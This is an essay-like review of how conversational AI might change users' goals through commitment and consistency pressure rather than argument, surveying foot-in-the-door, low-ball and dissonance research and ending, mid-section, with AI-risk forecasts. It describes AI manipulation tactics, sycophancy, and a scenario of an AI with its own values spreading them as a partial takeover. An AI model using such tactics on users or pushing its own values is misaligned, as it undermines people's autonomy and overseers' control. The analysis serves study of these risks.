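# How AI systems could change people's goals without arguing for the change

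## What it means to change a goal without argument

People's goals change throughout their lives, and only some of those changes come from argument. A law student takes a summer job in a restaurant kitchen, stays on, and three years later wants to open her own restaurant, though nobody argued that she should. Parents, employers, advertisers and governments have long shaped people's goals in similar ways, sometimes on purpose. Conversational AI systems, which include chat assistants and companion apps, are a newer source of influence. They run on large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text, and people increasingly ask them about health, money, relationships and work. Researchers disagree about whether these systems can change a person's goals without arguing for the change, and about what would be wrong with it if they did.

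For example, a graduate might ask an AI assistant for help choosing between school teaching and accountancy. In one version, the assistant argues for teaching by giving reasons. It describes the pay, the hours and the local shortage of teachers, and points out that the graduate has twice mentioned how much they liked explaining fractions to a younger brother. The graduate can check each point and reject any that fail.

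In the small-steps version, the assistant gives no reasons. It asks the graduate to write one line about who they are, starting from a time when they were useful to somebody. The graduate writes that they are someone who helps people understand things. The assistant then asks them to agree to a small first task, an hour of tutoring at the library, and to report back each week. The hour grows to an afternoon, and by spring the graduate is applying for teacher training and has stopped thinking about accountancy.

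In the small-steps version, the assistant only asked questions and made requests, so it stated nothing false. It made no threats, and the graduate could still choose accountancy throughout. Yet the graduate now has a goal they did not have in the autumn. Psychologists call the written line a commitment, an act or statement that ties a person, in their own eyes or others', to a position or course of action. They call the felt need to bring later choices and attitudes into line with a commitment consistency pressure. The foot-in-the-door technique is asking for something small (an hour) so that a larger related request (a term) is more likely to succeed.

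### Goals, and what they are not

A goal is a state of affairs that a person is disposed to work towards over time. Psychologists usually add that the person has a mental picture of that state. Ramnerö and Törneke (2014), in *On Having a Goal*, quote Elliot and Fryer's definition of a goal as a representation of a future object that someone "is committed to approach or avoid". *Goal Setting in Exercise and Physical Activity*, an expert statement for Exercise and Sports Science Australia, likewise says that wanting or even intending an outcome does not make it a goal until the person is committed enough to put feeling, thought and effort into getting it. For example, teaching is a goal for a graduate who spends evenings on application forms, but not for one who would just quite like to teach one day.

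Behaviour analysts, who explain conduct by its past consequences, reject the mental picture of goals. They treat a goal as a quality of the activity itself, so walking to the beach and walking to the town centre are different behaviours. Ramnerö and Törneke see the appeal of this view but object that people can talk about walking to town and never set off, and can work for things nobody has ever experienced, such as world peace. The disagreement affects whether to ask people about their goals or watch what they do. Doing both, over months, seems the only safe approach.

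Goals differ from beliefs, attitudes and single choices. Lee and Albarracín (2025), in *From beliefs to behavior*, define a belief as a judgement of how likely a thing is to have some attribute or outcome, and an attitude as an evaluation of it as good or bad. The graduate may believe that teachers get long holidays, and may view teaching favourably, without planning to teach. A single choice need not reflect a goal either, though economists often infer preferences from choices. The graduate might go to the library one Saturday because it is warm.

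Values are broader than any of these. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, traces the usual contrast between values and goals to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who held that people never reach a value such as fairness but use it to choose concrete goals, which they can reach. However, Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of values is the most widely used in psychology, defines values as goals that hold across situations. A study of "value change" may therefore concern something close to goals or something much more abstract, so it helps to check which meaning it uses.

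These distinctions matter because one can change without the others. Lee and Albarracín argue that a change in belief or attitude has little effect on behaviour unless the person already has an active aim it is relevant to, and that laboratory studies can exaggerate this effect by prompting people to connect the two. Most persuasion experiments measure attitudes, so if people rate teaching more highly after a chat with an AI system, that doesn't show what they will work towards. Attitude measures could also miss a change in goals. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, stress that behaviour often comes first and new preferences grow out of it. If so, an attitude survey after the graduate's first hour of tutoring might find no change even though one was under way.

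People hold some goals for their own sake and others only as means. Philosophers make a similar distinction about value. *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes intrinsic value as the value a thing has "for its own sake" and all other value as extrinsic. Argument can clearly change goals held as means. If the graduate wants to teach only for the steady income, redundancy figures could quickly end that goal. The same figures may not change the goal if the graduate wants to teach for its own sake.

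People can still reason about ends. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, distinguishes genuine moral learning, in which a user thinks over an AI's view, integrates it and feels that the new view is authentically theirs. But ends often change in other ways. Steinert reports five things that can shift a person's values: priming (activating an idea without the person's noticing), adaptation to new circumstances, identification with others, the maintenance of consistency, and direct persuasion. Only persuasion requires anybody to make a case. Means can also become ends, as when the graduate starts tutoring to find out about teaching and comes to like it enough to do it unpaid.

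### Forms of influence

Influence, the most general term, is anything that changes what a person believes, wants or does. It bypasses argument when it works by some means other than offering reasons for the change. Such influence can be harmless, as when people dress up for interviews or health campaigns print pictures of diseased lungs. The main named forms of influence follow, each with an example from the graduate's case.

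| Form | Working definition | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Rational persuasion | Offering reasons and evidence that the person can inspect and reject | Compare pay, hours and vacancies in both careers |
| Manipulation | Getting round or weakening the person's capacity to reason about the matter | Make the graduate feel guilty for caring about money |
| Deception | Causing false beliefs | Invent a wave of layoffs among accountants |
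| Coercion | Removing acceptable alternatives, typically by threat | Threaten to delete the graduate's saved CV unless they apply to teach |
| Nudging | Changing how options appear without removing any | Always list teaching first |

Most AI researchers treat deception as one kind of manipulation, so manipulation can occur without it. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) note that playing on someone's emotions to get them to act need not give them a false belief. The small-steps version could therefore be manipulation even though it contains no lie. Whether it is depends on how manipulation is defined, and researchers disagree about that.

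The division is partly a matter of wording. El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for both rational persuasion and manipulation. Jones and Bergen (2024) do the same in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, but note that other writers keep the word for the rational kind. The rest of the division is substantive. In the *International AI Safety Report*, a review that more than 100 experts helped to guide, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". They contrast it with honest and rational argument that leaves people authentically endorsing their new beliefs, but concede that the distinction is "contentious" in practice because researchers disagree about how to identify harmful manipulation and tell it from legitimate influence.

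Their definition requires the influence to be hidden, as do many others, including the one in *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models. This seems too narrow, because the assistant could then avoid the charge of manipulation just by announcing its method, for instance by telling the graduate that people who write such a line tend to follow through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that people commonly count nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as manipulation, even though these are hard to miss.

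Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as deliberately circumventing or depreciating someone's capacity to reason. Under this definition, it matters whether the graduate can still weigh accountancy properly after writing the line and with a weekly report due. The small steps can supply reasons of their own, since an hour with a struggling pupil teaches a person something about teaching. A graduate who enjoyed the tutoring and chose accordingly has learned from experience, but one who disliked it and applied anyway, because they had said who they were and told the assistant so every week, has not. An observer could find it hard to tell the two graduates apart.

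The word "deliberately" is also hard to apply. Jones and Bergen observe that it is difficult to ascribe intention to a language model, which may produce manipulative-looking text because its training data contained such text, because training rewarded it, or because someone instructed it to. Perhaps requests for small steps kept earlier users coming back, and nobody meant the graduate to become a teacher.

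A rival approach is to judge influence by whose interests it serves. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), on robots that adapt to their users, argues that manipulation is wrong because it replaces a user's reflective interests with the objectives of the system or its designer. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that prompts someone to stand up. If the agent does so because the person's vital signs suggest a health risk, it may be supporting them, but the same prompt may be exploitative if it is sent mainly to satisfy an insurer's compliance rule. By this standard, the small-steps version is worse if a training college pays the assistant's maker for each applicant.

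But it is hard to judge whether influence serves a person's own goals when it changes those goals, because the answer depends on whether we use the goals from before or after the change. In the autumn, the graduate had no settled aim for the assistant to serve. In the spring, they would endorse the outcome, but that endorsement is itself a product of the influence. Franklin and colleagues report that defenders of nudging say it guides people towards their own goals and leaves their end goals alone. That defence does not apply to a method that changes end goals. Franklin and colleagues suggest consulting higher-order preferences, including people's preferences about how their preferences are formed. The graduate might be glad to discover a vocation by trying it out, but resent that the assistant created one for them through weekly check-ins.

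Real conversations don't divide cleanly into those that argue for a new goal and those that change a goal without argument. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a sharp line between rational and manipulative persuasion, and give the selective use of facts as an example. An assistant that made five true points in favor of teaching but left out the starting salary would be hard to classify as either. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise while shaming the client's body.

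### From definitions to measurements

To test an AI system, researchers have to turn these ideas into something they can count. Akbulut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is the wrong done by how a person is influenced, and on their account it occurs whether or not the attempt succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that results. As a stand-in for process harm, they measure propensity, which is how often a system uses manipulative cues in its messages, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. For outcome harm, they measure efficacy, which is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change after dealing with the system, compared with a control group. In nine studies with 10,101 participants, the frequency of cues did not consistently predict efficacy.

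Neither measure fits the small-steps version well. A polite request to write a line and try an hour of tutoring might contain no listed cue. Akbulut and colleagues recorded a rating from 0 to 100, a commitment in principle and a commitment of money, all after a single conversation. That goes further than most experiments, which record only the rating, but a goal becomes apparent over a longer period.

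The same limit applies to much of the evidence that Bengio and colleagues review. They conclude that AI systems are often at least as effective as non-expert humans at changing people's views in experiments, where researchers generally ask participants how far they agree with a statement before and after. But their account of manipulation covers more than these experiments measure. They include unplanned effects, such as dependence on products that developers tuned to hold users' attention. They also note that research has shifted from mass-produced misleading content towards subtler things like emotional exploitation and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear.

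Four questions remain in dispute. The first is whether AI systems can change anything as deep as a goal. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports shifts in moral judgement that lasted 14 days, but in *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) a shift in value priorities had receded by the next task. The second is how much AI systems influence people by means other than information, since the large experiments that Akbulut and colleagues review suggest that facts have the most influence. The third is how much AI manipulation matters in everyday use. Bengio and colleagues find little systematic evidence that it is widespread or effective, while *Responsible Personalisation* warns of influence that accumulates over long use. The fourth is whether such influence wrongs the person, which two people could dispute even if they agreed on every detail of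 the graduate's winter.

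## How commitment and consistency pressure works

Robert Cialdini, an American psychologist, trained alongside salespeople and fundraisers to learn how they got people to agree to requests. One principle he drew from them, in his popular book *Influence* (1984), was consistency, which he described as pressure from oneself and from other people to stick to a commitment. Some people use this pressure on themselves, for instance by telling friends the date they will quit smoking. Most of the research is about cases where someone else creates the pressure.

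The process usually starts when a person does or says something small without much outside pressure. The act may slightly change how they see themselves, or make them feel obligated to whoever asked. When they later face a larger request or a question about their views, they answer it differently than they would have before the act. Isenberg and Brauer, in *Commitment and Consistency*, call the first step a preparatory act and note that almost any relevant act can serve, such as completing a survey or putting a bumper sticker on a car. The graduate's preparatory acts were the written line and the first hour of tutoring.

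Researchers can observe the small act and the later answer, but they mostly have to infer what happens in between, which is what matters for goals. If the graduate's view of themselves has changed, that change could lead to a new goal. If they only feel bound to the assistant they report to each week, they will probably stop once the reports end.

### The foot-in-the-door experiments

Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser ran the classic experiments on the foot-in-the-door technique in Palo Alto, California, and published them in 1966 as *Compliance Without Pressure*. In the first, they telephoned women picked at random from the directory, claiming to be from a consumers' organisation. They made a large request, asking each woman to let five or six men into her home for two hours to count and classify her household products. Three of the four groups of women had received a call from the same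 supposed organisation three days earlier.

| Group | What happened in the first call | Agreed to the home visit |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | The caller asked for answers to a short survey about household soaps, then put the questions | 52.8% |
| Agree-only | The caller asked the same thing, then said he was only lining up respondents | 33.3% |
| Familiarisation | The caller described the organisation and the survey but requested nothing | 27.8% |
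| Control | There was no first call | 22.2% |

Hearing about the organisation raised agreement slightly, and agreeing to a survey that never took place raised it by about the same amount again. Agreement rose much more in the group whose callers went on to ask the survey questions. Each group had only 36 women, though, and just four more agreed in the group that had only agreed to the survey than in the control group.

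*The safe-driving sign study*, Macmillan Learning's close reading of Freedman and Fraser's paper, highlights a detail that textbooks tend to omit. Only about two thirds of the women agreed to the survey, and Freedman and Fraser included the refusers in their percentages. None of the refusers later accepted the home visit, so nearly four in five of the women who answered the survey must have agreed to the visit. Freedman and Fraser were right to count everyone, because dropping the refusers would have meant comparing the more obliging two thirds of one group with the whole of another, and much of the difference could have come from that selection.

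In the second, more famous experiment, researchers went to homes and made one of four small requests. They asked people either to display a three-inch sign or to sign a petition, in support of either safe driving or keeping California beautiful. Two weeks later, different researchers, who did not know which request each household had received, asked to put a huge, badly lettered safe-driving sign in the front yard for seven to ten days. Of the people first asked to display the small safe-driving sign, 76 per cent agreed. About 47 per cent agreed across the other three groups, as did under 20 per cent of people who had received no earlier visit. These percentages again include people who refused the small request. Macmillan Learning could find no basis in the paper for the common claim that nearly everyone agreed to the small request.

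The 47 per cent figure is more interesting than the 76 per cent for the question of goals. People who had signed a petition about the beauty of California had made no commitment about road safety, and the second request came from a stranger with a different cause. Freedman and Fraser suggested that such people had become, in their own eyes, "the kind of person who does this sort of thing". If so, a small act can change how people see themselves, which is much more general than an opinion about signs. But this explanation was a guess, because Freedman and Fraser had not asked anyone how they saw themselves.

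Later studies found smaller effects. The meta-analysis *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (1984) found an average correlation of only 0.17 between getting a small request first and agreeing to the large one, even under the best conditions. That is roughly the difference between 42% and 58% of people agreeing. The technique also worked only for causes that benefit other people or society. This fits the idea that the first act gives people a flattering picture of themselves to live up to, and it suggests that the technique would work less well for a shop than for a charity.

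The length of the delay between the two requests made no overall difference in that meta-analysis, but its effect can depend on who makes the second request. In *When Manipulation Backfires*, Chartrand, Pinckert and Burger (1999) had either the same person or a different one make the second request, either immediately or two days later. Three of the four combinations increased agreement compared with making only the large request. When the same person made the second request immediately, agreement fell below that baseline, presumably because people felt they had already done enough.

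### The low-ball technique

In the low-ball technique, a requester gets someone to agree to something and then makes the terms worse. A car salesperson might agree on a price with a customer and then pretend to discover that the car costs $500 more. The requested act stays the same, unlike in the foot-in-the-door technique, where the requester moves on to a new and larger act.

Cialdini and colleagues tested the technique in 1978 by inviting students to a psychology experiment that began at seven in the morning. They told some students the start time at the outset and others only after they had agreed to come. About 24 per cent of the first group turned up, compared with 53 per cent of the second. Turning up at seven is better evidence than agreeing over the telephone, because it takes more effort.

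*The low-ball compliance procedure* (Burger and Caputo, 2015) pooled 19 published comparisons covering 1,749 people. After a low-ball, 53.7 per cent agreed to the more demanding request, compared with 32.6 per cent of people who heard the full terms from the start. The odds of agreeing were about 2.4 times as high, and the correlation was 0.21. *A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (Pascual, Carpenter and colleagues, 2016) found a nearly identical odds ratio, 2.47, and a correlation of 0.16 in a combined sample of 4,733. Burger and Caputo searched only English-language journals, and journals are less likely to publish studies in which a technique fails, so the true effect may be somewhat smaller.

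The size of the price rise seems to matter a lot. In a 1989 experiment by Wang, Brownstein and Katzev, people were asked to give the American Cancer Society $2, either all at once or in two stages. When the first stage was $1.50, 15 of 37 people gave the full amount, compared with 10 of 38 who were asked for $2 outright. When the first stage was $1, seven of 37 did, and when it was 50 cents, four of 37. The larger jumps therefore got fewer full donations than asking for $2 outright. People may have resented an obvious trick, or judged the new price against the old one, but Burger and Caputo found no direct test of either idea. The foot-in-the-door technique seems to work with much bigger jumps, from a few questions about soap to a two-hour search of the person's house, perhaps because a new request doesn't feel like a broken bargain.

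The two techniques also differ in what happens when the requester changes. Burger and Petty found in 1981 that the low-ball effect shrank or vanished when a second person announced the worse terms. In the lawn-sign study, agreement still rose substantially when a different person asked on behalf of a different cause. So the low-ball seems to work largely because people feel obligated to a particular requester, while the foot-in-the-door technique can change how they respond to other requesters too. Because its effect can outlast the original request and requester, only the foot-in-the-door technique looks like a possible way to give someone a new goal.

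### What strengthens and weakens a commitment

Cialdini says that commitments bind people most when they are active, public, effortful and freely chosen, but the evidence for these conditions is uneven.

Fairly direct evidence suggests that making a commitment public strengthens it. Burger and Cornelius (2003) interrupted some people before they could agree to a request on favorable terms. These people were less likely to accept the same request on worse terms than people who had agreed aloud. Isenberg and Brauer attribute the strength of public commitments to accountability. That may be right, but if so, a public commitment could produce a lot of compliance from people who haven't changed their minds and just don't want to look unreliable.

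People seem more likely to follow through on active commitments than on passive ones. Cioffi and Garner (1996) recruited student volunteers for an AIDS education project. Some volunteered by filling in a form saying they would take part, others by leaving blank a form saying they would not. About three quarters of the students who later turned up had volunteered actively. Cialdini thinks a written commitment also leaves a record that the writer cannot easily forget or deny. But stating an intention doesn't always affect behaviour much. Isenberg and Brauer cite a 1987 study in which students who said they expected to vote were more likely to do so, but Smith, Gerber and Orlich found no such effect when they repeated the procedure on a larger sample in 2003.

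It is less clear whether effort strengthens the effect. If people learn about themselves from what they do, they should learn more from a bigger first act. *Self-Inference and the Foot-in-the-Door Technique* separates the prediction that larger first requests should work better than smaller ones from the prediction that carrying out a request should work better than only agreeing to it. Freedman and Fraser's telephone study fits the second prediction. But *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found no positive relationship between effort and the size of the effect across studies. Pascual and colleagues found a stronger low-ball effect when the final request demanded more effort, but that result concerns the later act, not the first one.

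Results are more consistent on payment, which weakens the effect. Payment gives people another explanation for what they did. Burger and Caldwell (2003), in *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, asked people to sign a petition about homelessness and paid some of them $1 to do it. Those who were paid were less likely to describe themselves as altruistic, and two days later they were less willing to work on a canned food drive. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* likewise found that the effect depended on whether the first request came with an incentive.

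The same reasoning suggests that commitments should be stronger when people feel free to refuse. Isenberg and Brauer report that a small first request can be more effective when requesters tell people that the choice is theirs. However, Fillon, Souchet and colleagues (2023), in *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, judged only seven studies of this wording to be at low risk of bias. Those seven showed no clear effect (a standardised difference of 0.11, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.18 to 0.40). Free choice has also long been a condition of the best-known explanation of all these effects.

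### Three explanations

That explanation is cognitive dissonance, the theory that people find it unpleasant to hold inconsistent thoughts and try to remove the inconsistency. Leon Festinger proposed it in 1957 and tested it with James Carlsmith in 1959. They had Stanford students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as giving pegs quarter turns, then paid some $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. Afterwards the students rated how enjoyable the tasks were from −5 to +5. Those paid $1 gave an average rating of +1.35, compared with −0.05 for those paid $20 and −0.45 for students who had told no lie. Festinger and Carlsmith argued that $20 was enough to justify the lie. The students paid $1 lacked that justification, so they reduced the inconsistency by deciding that the tasks had been quite fun.

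In the 1960s, Daryl Bem proposed a different explanation, self-perception, which doesn't require anyone to feel discomfort. He argued that people often lack a clear view of their own attitudes and infer them much as an observer would, from what they have done and why. A student who has praised a task for only a dollar concludes that they must have liked it.

The third explanation is social obligation. Burger and Caputo describe two versions. People may feel committed to the person who asked, or they may worry about seeming insincere, cheap or lazy if they back out.

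| Explanation | What the first act leaves behind | When the effect should disappear | What should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-perception | A new conclusion about what one is like | When payment or pressure accounts for the act | Self-image, and possibly the goals that go with it |
| Cognitive dissonance | Discomfort at having acted against one's own views | When the act fits those views, or there is a good excuse for it | The attitude to that particular matter |
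| Social obligation | A debt to the requester, or a reputation to protect | When the requester leaves or never heard the promise | Compliance only |

The explanations lead to different predictions about the graduate. Dissonance requires a conflict, and the graduate had no settled view that an hour of tutoring could contradict. Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed in 1977 that dissonance applies to acts people would normally reject, while self-perception applies to acts they already find acceptable. On that account, self-perception applies to the small-steps version, and the graduate could form a lasting view of themselves as a teacher. If social obligation is the explanation, the tutoring should last about as long as the weekly reports do.

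Self-perception is the explanation of the foot-in-the-door technique with the best direct support. In *To comply or not comply*, Snyder and Cunningham (1975) telephoned some people with a request to answer eight questions, which nearly everyone accepts, and others with a request to answer fifty, which nearly everyone refuses. A different organisation then asked both groups to answer thirty. About 52 per cent of the first group agreed. The people who had refused the fifty questions agreed less often than people who had received no earlier call, as one would expect if they had concluded that they were not the sort to do surveys. A sense of obligation to the first caller could not explain the result, because the second request came from a different organisation. The $1 petition study also supports self-perception and is one of the few to have measured self-image. The main evidence against self-perception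 is the lack of a link with effort.

Cialdini and colleagues tested dissonance and self-perception as explanations for the low-ball technique and rejected both. They concluded that people become committed to the act itself. Burger and Caputo reply that the same findings fit a commitment to the requester or a concern for appearances, and they expect several processes to operate at once. This seems likely, but it means we can't tell from someone's compliance alone whether anything about them has changed.

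### The 2024 replication

In the 1960s, dissonance researchers changed their standard method from varying payment to varying how free people felt to refuse. Students wrote an essay against their own opinion after being either reminded that it was up to them or simply told to write it. Studies typically reported that only the students who had felt free moved towards the essay's position. Researchers came to treat choice as necessary for the effect and, as FORRT's *Cognitive Dissonance* recounts, as a way to distinguish dissonance from rival explanations.

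Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had ten people per group and reported a very large effect of 2.40 standard deviations. In most laboratories, the topic was a rise in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the rise after the experimenter reminded them that taking part was voluntary and obtained their consent. A second group was told to write the same arguments. A third group freely wrote about other policies that the university might look into. The reminder made students feel freer. On average, the first group rated their freedom at 6.50 out of 9, and the second group rated theirs at 4.44.

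Feeling free to refuse had no effect on the students' attitudes. On a scale from 1 to 9, where higher numbers meant more support for the fee rise, students who had felt free to refuse averaged 2.60 and students under instruction averaged 2.66. Writing the essay did have an effect. Students who had written about something else averaged 2.14, which was 0.26 standard deviations below the essay writers who had felt free to refuse.

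Most of the laboratories had also asked students for their views at least a week beforehand. Since then, both groups of essay writers had moved about one point towards the fee rise, but the students with the neutral topic had also moved half a point. The essay therefore accounts for about half a point on a nine-point scale, and on average the writers remained firmly against higher fees.

This result removes the finding that had distinguished dissonance theory from rival theories. People still shift a little towards a position after writing in favour of it, but several theories predict that. Vaidis and colleagues note that Festinger's original theory was about inconsistency and that choice was added later, so the essay's effect could still support the original theory. Willem Sleegers, one of the two lead authors, went slightly further, saying in the Association for Psychological Science's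 *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance* that this effect "tends to support the core hypothesis" of the theory.

The evidence is mixed for the theory that discomfort drives the change. Essay writers reported more discomfort and conflict than the neutral group. Vaidis and colleagues treat this as evidence against self-perception, since Bem's account involves no discomfort. But people could dislike writing against their opinion and then change it for an unrelated reason. Two other results fit poorly with the discomfort theory. Among the students who had felt free to refuse, those who felt worse while writing ended up less favourable to the fee rise, and there was no sign in the analysis that writing the essay changed attitudes by causing discomfort.

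A fourth explanation is self-persuasion, in which people come up with reasons for a position and find some of them convincing. The experiment doesn't rule this out, because the neutral group hadn't spent several minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees. Another group that read somebody else's arguments would have helped to show how much of the effect came from the arguments alone. If self-persuasion explains the result, the essay is a poor example of influence that bypasses argument, because the student supplied the arguments. It wouldn't be ordinary rational persuasion either, because the experimenters chose the side and the instructions allowed only reasons that supported it.

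Critics argued that the replication had not tested dissonance fairly. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones pointed out that students instructed to write the essay still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. These students may also have felt free enough to experience dissonance, in which case the replication compared two groups that had effectively received the same treatment. Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data by how free each student had felt and found that essay writers aligned their attitudes with the essay only if they reported high freedom of choice.

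Vaidis, Sleegers and eight of their co-authors replied in *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024). They found nine earlier studies whose low-choice groups had felt even freer, and whose researchers had all interpreted their results as support for dissonance. They also objected that the reanalysis was correlational and unplanned. Students with strong views against higher fees might both resist changing them and feel less free while writing. This is a serious problem, because the reanalysis gives up the random assignment that was the point of the experiment. But the worry about the low-choice group stands, because a stricter instruction might have produced a difference. Only another experiment could settle that.

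The critics also blamed the pandemic, the length of the essays and a short filler task at the start of each session. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people are nearly always doing something beforehand, such as washing dishes, so if a filler task could cancel the effect, the effect would hardly ever occur in real life. They also reviewed 104 earlier studies that used the essay method and found a median of 13.5 people per group, below the 86 needed to detect an effect of typical size for social psychology. None of those studies was preregistered either, so they are not firm evidence that free choice makes people adopt the positions they argue for.

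### Choice blindness

People sometimes defend a choice they never made or an opinion they never held. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues at Lund University named this choice blindness in 2005. They showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the researchers used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. On the rest, they explained why they had preferred the face they had rejected, sometimes mentioning features that only that face had.

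Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) applied the method to politics in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In their first experiment, 140 people gave their opinions on current political issues, and the experimenters secretly altered some of the answers to show the opposite position. One group then checked the altered answers, while the other also explained the thinking behind them. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again later in the session and a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the false answers, and considerably further in the group that had given explanations. A second experiment with 232 people produced the same results. People who did better on a test of analytical thinking corrected more of the alterations, but people who were more involved in politics did not.

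The participants in these experiments believed they had committed to the new position, but they had not. If anything, they had taken a small step away from it. Bem's account explains this well, since people who learn their past views from a questionnaire will be misled if the questionnaire is wrong. Obligation is a poor explanation because nobody had asked the participants for anything. The larger shift among those who gave explanations again suggests that people partly argue themselves into the position. Unlike the small-steps version, this method depends on deception.

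### Single acts and lasting goals

Most of this research records a single act. Foot-in-the-door and low-ball studies typically count how many people agree to one more request, made between a few seconds and two weeks later. The women in Palo Alto and the students who turned up at seven in the morning could comply without wanting anything new. The essay studies measure attitudes instead, usually within minutes. Strandberg and colleagues also measured attitudes, but after a week, which is unusually long for this field. None of the experiments compared people's goals before the first small act with their goals some months later, when the requester was no longer involved.

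Isenberg and Brauer cite research on pledges to save energy and water, which comes closer because the outcome is a habit that has to continue, although many people who sign these pledges presumably approve of saving energy already. They also describe an exercise by Bruneau and colleagues (2020) that showed people that they were inconsistent in blaming whole groups for the acts of individuals. The exercise reduced hostility towards Muslims, and the effect was long-lasting. But pointing out a double standard to someone is close to giving them an argument.

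The preprint *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* responds to the failed replication with evidence from outside the psychology laboratory, including studies of military conscription and college fraternity hazing. These commitments last for months or years and can reorganise a person's life, so they are a better place to look for changed goals than a five-minute essay. But they also involve companions, training and new experience, so it is hard to say how much of any change comes from consistency, and the same is true of the graduate's winter of tutoring.

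## The case that AI systems will reshape people's goals

Freedman and Fraser's researchers contacted each household only once or twice. A chat assistant can talk to the same person every day for years, so it has far more time to build on a small first step. Several writers on AI risk argue that such systems will change what large numbers of people want. They mostly discuss persuasion in general, but much of their argument also applies to commitment.

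### Kokotajlo, Barnes and Grace

In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) expected AI to improve existing methods of influence. Campaigns already tested messages on focus groups, and recommendation algorithms selected much of people's news. Language models would add chatbots that persuade people directly and coaches that tell a human persuader what to say next. Kokotajlo thought the main advantage would be data. Some strategies work only in exactly the right form, and no human gets enough attempts to find it, but software could learn it from millions of conversations with similar people.

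Kokotajlo's illustration is close to the small-steps version of the graduate's story. A tool gets people to consider and reject the idea that they live in a simulation, then challenges them to justify their prejudice against conscious machines. When they get flustered, it responds sympathetically and changes the subject. A week later, about half of them go along with an argument for machine rights that only a tenth would otherwise have accepted. Kokotajlo made these figures up. He expected progress to be gradual and defences to improve too, so that society would get only somewhat worse at reasoning together. Still, he gave a 5 per cent chance that the problem would matter more than AI alignment, the task of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

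Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, thought a shortage of personal attention was the main limit on persuasion. Advertising and political canvassing have small effects, but a partner or close friend probably has a much larger one, and AI systems could give anyone that kind of attention. She described two moderate levels of persuasive ability. A companion system would reach the first if, after some months, a typical user had an even chance of being attached to it and as open to its opinions as to those of a charismatic, opinionated partner. An assistant would reach the second if a typical user had an even chance of trusting it over their friends on questions they couldn't check, because its answers had been right when they could check them.

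Barnes gave each of these a 30 per cent chance of becoming technically possible at least a year before AI systems could plan strategically over long periods. She gave a 15 per cent chance to a much stronger ability, where the system wins over people who know it may be lying, so that about half of them trust it more than other sources for the next few days. She called the numbers "very made-up" and thought the whole threat was perhaps a tenth as large as the usual scenarios in which AI systems seek power.

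Both essays are mainly about people using AI to persuade other people, whereas Grace (2024), in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*, considers an AI system with unusual values of its own. Grace argues that a system cleverer than most people but unable to take over the world would usually do better by promoting its values openly. Writers on AI risk often assume that it would instead hide them until it could seize control. If the system liked red vertical stripes near the letter X, it could promote them by designing a logo for a popular cause or coining a slang word. A system that talks to billions of people a day could also take its values for granted in conversation, or imply that elites share them. Control of 1 per cent of the world might bring something like 1 per cent of the future, so a system needn't risk everything on gaining total control.

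If Grace is right, attempts to change human values will come before AI systems can take over the world and will be easier to notice than secret plotting. She says she hasn't thought the argument through at length, and she limits it to fairly superficial values, meaning things people want as means or because of their circumstances. She also thinks some of these changes could be harmless. But people can come to want something for its own sake after first wanting it as a means, so the limit may be less reassuring than it seems.

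### Forecasts that have come due

Barnes wrote scenarios for five and ten years ahead, and the five-year mark is about now. Her technical forecasts have held up well. She expected conversational AI, realistic avatars and generated video to be well developed by this point, and they are. Kokotajlo had said only that halfway-decent chatbots might arrive before human-level AI, which was far too cautious.

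Barnes also predicted how assistants would go wrong. In her central scenario, developers rely heavily on user feedback, and assistants learn to give people good arguments for what they already think. Something like this has happened, and *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) cites a disclosure by OpenAI that year as an example of how learning from user feedback can lead to sycophancy.

Other forecasts can be checked in principle but contain little about influence. In Barnes's pessimistic scenario, nearly all teenagers have tried a romantic chatbot by now and 30 per cent of young single people use one regularly. In her optimistic scenario, about 5 per cent of people use them and feel embarrassed about it. A survey could show which scenario is closer to reality, but it wouldn't measure whether the chatbots had changed users' minds. Her probabilities are even harder to score, because scoring them would require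 a trial in which ordinary people used a companion or assistant for months while researchers tracked whom they trusted. Grace gave no dates. Sycophancy, the best-documented influence so far, doesn't fit Grace's account well, because a sycophantic system flatters the user's values without promoting any of its own.

### What an AI system has that a salesperson lacks

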